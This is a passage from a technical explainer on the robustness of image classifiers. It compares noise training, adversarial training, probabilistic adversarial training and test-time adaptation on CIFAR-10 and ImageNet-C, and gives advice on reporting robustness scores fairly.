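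Raman and colleagues call the source of random perturbations a "lazy adversary", who chooses a distribution and then takes whatever it produces. The any-failure measure describes a slightly more active attacker. For example, if a thief can show a stolen phone ten randomly altered photos of its owner before it locks, the any-success version of the same formula, with k = 10, gives the chance that at least one photo works.

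Even a very strict ρ leaves room for errors close to the input, which matters when an attacker can search for them. If the decision boundary is flat and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball, a CIFAR-10 image could pass at ρ = 0.000001 and still have an error that an attack could find with a tenth of the perturbation budget. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest error may matter more than how common errors are.

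## What training on perturbed data changes

A developer whose model does badly in a perturbation test can train it on randomly perturbed inputs, train it on adversarial inputs, or let it adapt to unlabelled inputs during use. Each method reduces one mismatch but can increase another, and changes what the next test measures.

Suppose the developer adds the test perturbation to a share s of the training inputs and leaves the rest clean. The training distribution becomes (1 − s)p + sq, and its total variation distances are

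from the perturbed distribution q: (1 − s) · TV(p, q)

from the clean distribution p: s · TV(p, q)

With s = 0.5, the training data is half as far from q as before, but it is now equally far from clean inputs, which it used to match exactly. Its distance from a third distribution, such as foggy photos, may hardly change.

### Training on noise

Ford and colleagues trained one InceptionV3 network on clean photos and another on photos with Gaussian noise. For each noisy photo they drew the noise strength σ at random between 0 and 0.4, so the second network also saw nearly clean photos. This probably helped to keep its clean accuracy at 74.2%, only 1.7 points below the first network's. The table shows how both did on twelve of ImageNet-C's fifteen types of damage, averaged over the five severities. (The software for the other three would not run.)

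| Damage | Trained on clean photos | Trained with noise | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | +28.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | +28.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | +7.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 46.8% | 51.6% | +4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
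| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% | +1.4 |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |

Average accuracy over the eleven types other than Gaussian noise rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Shot and impulse noise, which look much like Gaussian noise, account for two-thirds of that gain. Accuracy on the other nine types rose by an average of only 3.0 points. The losses grew with severity. The noise-trained network was 2 points behind in the lightest fog and 11 points behind in the heaviest.

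The losses probably occur because noise fills a photo with faint differences between pixels, so a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint differences, including those that reveal an object in fog or low contrast. Training noise that is too strong can also lower average accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, training with σ up to 0.1 raised average accuracy, excluding Gaussian noise, from 76.3% to 81.2%, but training with σ up to 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%.

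Training on one kind of noise carries over well to similar kinds. For *PRBench*, researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise. (Laplace noise has more very small and very large values than Gaussian noise.) They then measured the share of each network's correct answers that stayed correct under Gaussian noise at a strength setting of 0.08. A network trained without noise kept 61.9%, and the one trained on uniform noise kept 82.5%. Training on Laplace noise worked almost as well as training on Gaussian noise itself, with 92.1% kept compared to 92.2%.

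After a network is trained on noise, its accuracy in the same noise measures how well it performs on a perturbation it was trained on, as C does in a retrained control. It no longer measures the effect of a mismatch between training and test data. Shot noise would be too similar to the training noise to show how the network performs on unfamiliar perturbations.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks every training image and trains the model on the result. The aim is to find the model parameters θ that give the

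minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The attack is the inner maximization, and the software repeats it as the model changes during training. The training data therefore change too, approximating the worst distribution within the perturbation budget for the current model.

Ford and colleagues compared a network trained this way with an ordinary one and a noise-trained one on CIFAR-10-C:

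| Damage | Ordinary | Trained with noise (σ up to 0.1) | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7% | 19.4% | 55.3% |

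Training on noise and training on attacks each improved the average result by more than four points, but both worsened the result in fog by about 18 points, so either would be a mistake for a camera in a foggy place. Compared with training on noise, training on attacks did less damage under low contrast and did better on all five kinds of blur, but it helped less with noise.

The attack-trained network never trained on random noise, so its 82.8% on shot noise is evidence of transfer, unlike the noise-trained network's 91.8%. On attacks, the noise-trained network's score is the one that is evidence of transfer. If the tester uses the same attack and budget that the developer trained with, the attack-trained network's score shows how well the training worked and may not apply to a different norm, a larger budget or a stronger search.

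### PRBench

*PRBench* allows a broader comparison, with 229 models covering seven image collections, ten network designs and 13 training methods. Six of the methods train on attacks. Several others aim at probabilistic robustness and train on random perturbations, either all of them equally or, as in Robey and colleagues' method, mainly the most harmful ones. The hybrid method AT-PR runs several attacks on each image and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors.

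The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Answers kept" is the share of a network's right answers that stay right under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per colour value, where 0.03 is roughly the attack's budget. The last two columns show this share multiplied by clean accuracy, which is the share of all pictures that the network gets right both before and after the noise.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Answers kept, 0.03 | Answers kept, 0.12 | Right before and after, 0.03 | Right before and after, 0.12 |
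|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | about 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| Attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Training on attacks improved adversarial and probabilistic robustness together, but lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 21 points depending on the method. Training on random perturbations lowered it less, but left the networks almost defenceless against strong attacks. The columns for answers kept support the benchmark's main conclusion that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training. The researchers cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

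That suggestion depends on leaving out the pictures that a network gets wrong when they are clean. Under mild noise, the PGD-trained network keeps a larger share of its correct answers than the ordinary network does, but it starts with fewer. It is right on 83.5% of all pictures under mild noise, the same as without noise, while the ordinary network is right on 92.6%. Under noise four times as strong, the PGD-trained network does better, with 79.5% against 44.6%. A developer who expects mild noise and no attackers would do better with ordinary or noise training.

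The researchers deliberately exclude errors on clean inputs because they see no value in a model that is consistently wrong. They fault Robey and colleagues' code for including them. Both choices are sensible, but the resulting scores are not comparable, even when they have the same name. A tester who reports the share of answers kept under perturbation should also report clean accuracy.

Training on attacks also widened the gap between results on training and test data. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 25 points higher on its training pictures than on test pictures, so checking robustness on training data would greatly overstate it. (*PRBench* also lists a gap of 11.4 points for this network's probabilistic robustness in mild noise. That is impossible with a test score of 99.6%, since the training score can't exceed 100%, so the gap probably comes from a calculation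 that includes clean errors.) The methods also differed in speed, with one pass through the training data taking 3 seconds for ordinary or noise training, 30 for PGD, 61 for Robey and colleagues' method and 160 for AT-PR.

### Why noise training does little against attacks

Sutton and colleagues tested noise training on its own, using nine of their two-class CIFAR-10 tasks. Each network had an extra first layer that added fresh uniform noise to every picture during training and was switched off afterwards. The figures below are averages over the nine tasks, calculated from their results on test pictures. The attack length is averaged only over pictures where the attack succeeded.

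| Largest training noise per colour value | Clean accuracy | Open to attack | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Training with noise strong enough to turn a black pixel white still left nine in ten pictures open to attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by nine points. The average attack length grew only from 0.91 to 1.01. Sutton and colleagues point out that part of that increase may not be real. The less accurate network misclassifies many pictures near its decision boundary even without an attack, so the pictures that need the shortest attacks drop out of the average. Noise drawn from a ball instead of a cube, with about the same typical length, gave similar results.

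Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved adversarial robustness. In their experiments, noise training and adversarial training both increased the level of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

One cause of the asymmetry is that the perturbations an attack can choose from include all random noise of the same maximum size. A network that makes no errors on any of these perturbations therefore also withstands the noise, but a network that withstands the noise can still fail under attack.

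The other cause is that random noise rarely lands on the network's nearby errors. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, with new noise each time. If one in 10,000 noisy copies of a picture is an error, the 200 copies have only a 2% chance of including one. Correct but low-confidence answers still push the decision boundary away, but only weakly. An attack searches for the nearby error in every pass. After training with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures still had an error rate of at least one in 1,000 under that noise. If the boundary is flat, each of those pictures has an error within a distance of 0.31.

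### Which directions the training covers

Rajput offers a more general account of when training helps, called the matching principle. It compares the directions in which inputs will change in use with the directions in which training makes the model less sensitive. In a linear model, if the penalty on direction i has strength μᵢ and the overall weight of the penalty is λ, sensitivity shrinks to

original sensitivity / (1 + 2λμᵢ)

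If a model has a sensitivity of 1 to each of two inputs, u and v, and λ = 10, a penalty of strength 1 on v alone reduces the sensitivity to v to 1/21 and leaves the sensitivity to u at 1. If users' inputs vary in u, this penalty doesn't help, however large λ is. A penalty of 0.5 on each input reduces both sensitivities to 1/11. Rajput therefore recommends penalising all directions equally when the developer doesn't know how inputs will vary, for example by training with Gaussian noise.

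In deep networks the support is experimental. Rajput trained a vision transformer, a network design that processes an image in patches, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 50.2% | – |
| Rajput's matched penalty | 81.0% | 73.8% | 16.6% |
| On PGD attacks | 64.7% | 62.2% | 44.6% |

The ranking of the two trained networks reverses between the last two columns, so no single score can rank them. On noisy inputs, training on attacks also beat ordinary training here, as it did for strong noise in *PRBench*.

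The advice to treat all directions equally is less safe than the theorem implies, because the proof covers only changes that are added to an input and don't depend on it. Lowering the contrast moves each pixel towards grey by an amount that depends on the pixel, and fog hides some photos more than others. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks got worse under these two kinds of damage. Making a network less sensitive in every direction can also make it less sensitive to a faint object it needs to detect. Rajput warns that too large a penalty can lower clean accuracy.

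### Training on typical errors instead of the worst

The method that Zhang and colleagues call probabilistic adversarial training is an attempt to improve probabilistic robustness further. Each round has three steps:

1. For each training image x, start from a random image and take many small steps that raise the loss and keep the result close to x, with some random noise in each step. The outcome is roughly a draw x′ from a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(c₂L(x′) − c₁‖x′ − x‖²), where c₁ and c₂ set the balance between closeness and loss.
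2. Give each image i in the batch the weight exp(−βLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−βLⱼ), so that images with an extreme loss count for less.
3. Update the model to lower the weighted loss.

Ordinary adversarial training trains on the worst error the attack can find, while this method samples from the whole range of nearby errors. The results fit that difference. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this method achieved 80.6% probabilistic robustness under the strongest noise tested, compared with 77.0% for PGD training, but only 32.5% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 45.8%. At half the noise strength, the gain in probabilistic robustness shrank to 0.3 points. Clean accuracy was about the same. A developer would have reason to prefer this method only if they expected heavy noise and few attackers.

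The weights in step 2 may matter less than Zhang and colleagues believe. In one of their tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, leaving the weights out lowered the score from 67.1% to 64.0%. But they give β = 0.001 as an example value. At that value, an image with a loss of 10 still has 99% of the weight of an image with a loss of zero. Random differences between training runs could explain some of the drop in score.

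Scores for the same method also vary between papers. A ResNet-18 trained with AT-PR on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 86.4% in *PRBench* and 80.3% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Anyone testing a new training method should therefore retrain the older ones under the same conditions instead of copying their published scores.

### Adapting to the test inputs

A developer can also leave the training data alone and let the model adjust to the inputs it receives. The simplest way uses batch normalization, which rescales each internal signal z of a network to

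(z − μ) / √v

where μ is the signal's mean and v its variance. The network normally uses values of μ and v stored from training. Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean photos, but a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 1 in fog. With the stored values, a signal of 15 in fog becomes (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5, which later layers would treat as extreme. With values computed from the foggy photos it becomes (15 − 14)/1 = 1, which is unremarkable.

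The adjustment needs no labels and doesn't change the network's other parameters. Schneider and colleagues found that it lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. It needs a reasonable number of images, since a mean or variance computed from a handful is inaccurate. The images should also be varied, because if a foggy batch contains only pictures of dogs, the new values will reflect the dogs as well as the fog.

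Test-time training changes more of the network and can work with one image. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to do two things at once: name the object in a picture, and tell whether software had turned the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The software knows how far it turned a picture, so the second task supplies its own labels, even for a test image. For each test image, the procedure is:

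1. Make randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, and turn them by known angles.
2. Take ten training steps on the turning task, changing only the layers that both tasks share.
3. Name the object with the changed network.
4. Restore the original network before the next image.

An online version takes one step per image and does not restore the model afterward, so the changes accumulate. Both versions beat a fixed network trained on the same two tasks on every type of damage in ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The benefit depends on whether the second task makes sense for the object. On video frames, accuracy for dogs rose from 15.5% to 22.4%, while accuracy for aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. An aeroplane can appear at almost any angle, so it gives few clues about how far the software rotated the picture.

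Sun and colleagues also compared the online version with a method that trains in advance on labelled clean pictures and the entire unlabelled test set. The online version made fewer errors on 13 of 15 types of damage, although it had seen less of the test data at every point. They attribute this to the online version being able to forget what it learned from clean pictures and adapt to the ones arriving now, whereas the other method has to handle both clean and damaged pictures.

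A model that keeps adapting to new conditions can forget what it learned in training and then perform poorly when the earlier conditions return. A camera that adapts to a week of fog, for example, may do worse on the first clear day than if it had never adapted. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists this forgetting as one of two main dangers. The other is that errors build on each other, because many methods treat the model's own answers as labels and so train it on its mistakes.

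### Why adapted scores need a separate column

A fixed model has one accuracy on the perturbed distribution, and adding test items only makes the estimate more precise, but an adapting model's accuracy can change during the test. On ImageNet-C, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images. Sun and colleagues write that the curves look "as if we were training on the test set", although the method used no test labels. If accuracy climbs steadily from 20% to 40%, the tester will report 30% for the whole test, or 25% after stopping halfway, but the model will perform at either level only briefly for users.

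The order of the inputs matters too. Sun and colleagues shuffled the test images, so each type of damage arrived as a steady stream with all kinds of objects mixed together. Real inputs often come in runs of similar scenes, and the weather can change suddenly. The usual standard error is unreliable here because each answer depends on earlier inputs. Running the test in several orders gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

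An adapted network should be compared with the same network held fixed, on the same inputs. If B is the fixed network's accuracy and B′ the adapted one's, then B′ − B is the gain from adapting. If C is the retrained control's accuracy, C − B measures how much there was to gain. The tester should report accuracy separately for the beginning and end of the test, along with the batch size and the order of the inputs.

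To get a score comparable with other models', the tester can stop adapting the network at a chosen point, freeze it, and score it on perturbed inputs it hasn't seen. Scoring the frozen network on clean inputs too will show how much its performance on them fell during adaptation.
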